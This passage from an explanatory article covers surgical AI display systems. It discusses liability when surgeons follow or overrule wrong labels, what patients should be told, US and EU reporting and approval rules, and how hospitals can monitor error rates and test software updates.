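The surgeon still makes the final decision, and may be negligent in following a wrong label if a reasonably prudent surgeon would have recognised the mistake. A surgeon who clipped the common bile duct because the overlay labelled it "cystic duct" would find that hard to defend if the critical view was plainly incomplete. A surgeon who drilled into an artery because the display was three millimetres out would have a better defence if the system had just passed a landmark check close to the target. Courts have been reluctant to excuse doctors who blame a tool,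 and have held some liable after they relied on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software.

Overriding a correct label can also lead to a claim. The white paper gives the example of a surgeon who dismisses a correct warning because it contradicts an earlier judgement, then cuts the common bile duct. The claim would probably depend on what the surgeon did after the warning. Taking an X-ray and misreading it in good faith is easier to defend than clipping the duct without another look, because checking would have taken only a few minutes.

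A surgeon can't avoid the liability problem by ignoring the AI and following standard practice. The white paper cites a survey in which members of the public did not judge doctors less liable for a bad outcome if the doctors had rejected AI advice to depart from the standard of care. The survey is evidence of what a jury might think, but it doesn't show what the law requires.

A developer may be liable for a defective design, inadequate testing or a failure to warn. If a company knows that its model has not been tested on severely inflamed gallbladders, it should tell surgeons explicitly. A hospital may be negligent if it buys an unsuitable system, fails to install a necessary update, or keeps using a system it knows performs badly. Contracts can shift the cost of liability between them, so the hospital's lawyers should look for disclaimers and clauses that make the hospital pay for the developer's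 mistakes.

Complete recordings make all of this easier to decide, and some surgeons may not want them for that reason. A video showing a correct warning seconds before a surgeon cut the duct would be powerful evidence against that surgeon. But without a recording, a surgeon who was misled by the display has little way to prove it.

### What patients should be told

Before the operation, the surgeon should explain what the AI does, how it could fail, and how the team will check and overrule it. The white paper also recommends discussing the surgeon's training and experience with the system, and the option of operating without it. An honest explanation of a gallbladder overlay would mention that no study has shown that such systems reduce bile duct injuries. I would add any payments the surgeon has received from the manufacturer, which a patient might reasonably want to know about.

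A patient's consent to the use of AI during an operation is separate from consent to let a company train models on the video. A signed consent form also doesn't excuse careless treatment. A surgeon isn't liable just because an unavoidable risk they had explained occurred, but they may be liable if they didn't take reasonable steps to reduce it.

The hospital should tell the patient about a suspected error without waiting for the investigation to finish. It can describe the injury and the treatment needed, say that the display may have been wrong, and explain what it doesn't yet know. It should avoid blaming the AI or the surgeon until someone has examined the records.

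### Duties in the United States and the European Union

US rules don't require patient trials for most AI devices. Under the 510(k) route, the manufacturer usually shows that its product is similar enough to one already on the market, and the earlier product may have had no AI. Reuters reports that staff cuts in early 2025 removed about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the FDA unit that helped assess such devices. The health department says the FDA still applies the same rigorous standards.

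A manufacturer can also ask FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which sets out how it expects to modify and retest a model. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. This lets a company correct a model quickly, but a hospital's software may also start labelling ducts differently without a new FDA review. King's College London's *AI-powered surgical robots could transform surgery if regulatory gaps are closed* (2026) describes a paper arguing that approving a fixed design is a poor fit for AI that changes after deployment.

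The US reporting regulation, 21 CFR Part 803, covers manufacturers, importers and the facilities that use devices, including hospitals. Manufacturers have to report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Babic and colleagues describe the manufacturer's deadlines. The usual report is due within 30 days, and a five-day report is generally needed only when the company has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. A hospital should check its own deadline in the current regulation.

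User error counts as a possible factor in a reportable event, so a hospital can't leave out a case on the grounds that the surgeon should have noticed the wrong label. The manufacturer may have to report a near miss even though nobody was hurt, so the hospital should tell the company about it. Staff can also report directly to FDA, but a voluntary report doesn't satisfy the mandatory duty, according to RAPS's *North America*, a guide to the regulations.

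In the European Union, surgical AI comes under the medical device rules and the 2024 AI Act. The Act sets requirements for testing, training data, risk management and cybersecurity according to a system's level of risk. Its requirements take effect in stages, so a hospital should ask the manufacturer which ones apply to the product and when. The device rules require manufacturers to issue field safety notices when they correct a safety problem.

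A hospital should read notices from other countries too. Ren and colleagues found 16 AI devices with problems recorded both in the FDA's database and in notices from regulators in 18 European countries. Eight of these were recalled in the US, compared with 22 of the 826 devices that appeared in neither source. Some of the European notices were probably about the recall itself, so they wouldn't always have given an earlier warning.

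### Monitoring in routine use

The white paper recommends a central committee that includes clinicians, AI specialists and patients, with regular audits of every system in use. If each department buys its own software, nobody may know which versions the hospital is running. For a surgical display, the committee could ask for these records from every operation:

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
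| Every operation in which the system ran | The number needed to turn errors into a rate |
| Wrong labels that someone caught in time | Dangerous errors that haven't yet caused an injury |
| Disagreements between surgeon and system, and who was right | Whether surgeons overrule the right labels |
| Frozen, late or withheld labels | Faults in the live system, or more difficult images |
| Results of landmark checks | Loss of accuracy in navigation |
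| Software version and hardware revisions | Whether a problem began with a change |

Near misses are worth reporting because they are much more common than injuries. But staff can report only the errors they notice, and the most dangerous errors are wrong labels that staff believe. Reviewers should therefore also check the labels in a random sample of recordings, including those of operations that went well.

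A single hospital can easily miss a change in the error rate because it sees so few errors. At an error rate of 1.5%, a hospital that does 200 operations a year should expect three with a wrong label. Suppose it starts an investigation when the count reaches seven, which would happen by chance in about 3% of years. If an update doubled the error rate, the count would still reach seven in only about 39% of years. Twenty such hospitals pooling their counts would expect 60 errors a year before the update and 120 after it, a difference that would be hard to miss. The white paper suggests sharing this kind of information through the databases that specialty societies already run.

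A hospital can test an update much faster if it keeps a fixed set of its own recordings, say 100, and runs the old and new versions on all of them. Surgeons then review each case in which the two versions differ on the name or outline of a critical structure. Because both versions label the same patients, even three changed ducts in 100 recordings are easy to find. This test can't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the random reviews have to continue.

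Recorded video also can't show whether a new version works with the hospital's equipment. The 2023 TruDi fault affected one software version when surgeons used it with a particular curette, and the 2025 fault depended on which revisions of two parts were used together. After every software or hardware change, staff should run a landmark check with each type of instrument. The hospital should keep automatic updates off until then, and keep the old version in case it has to go back to it.
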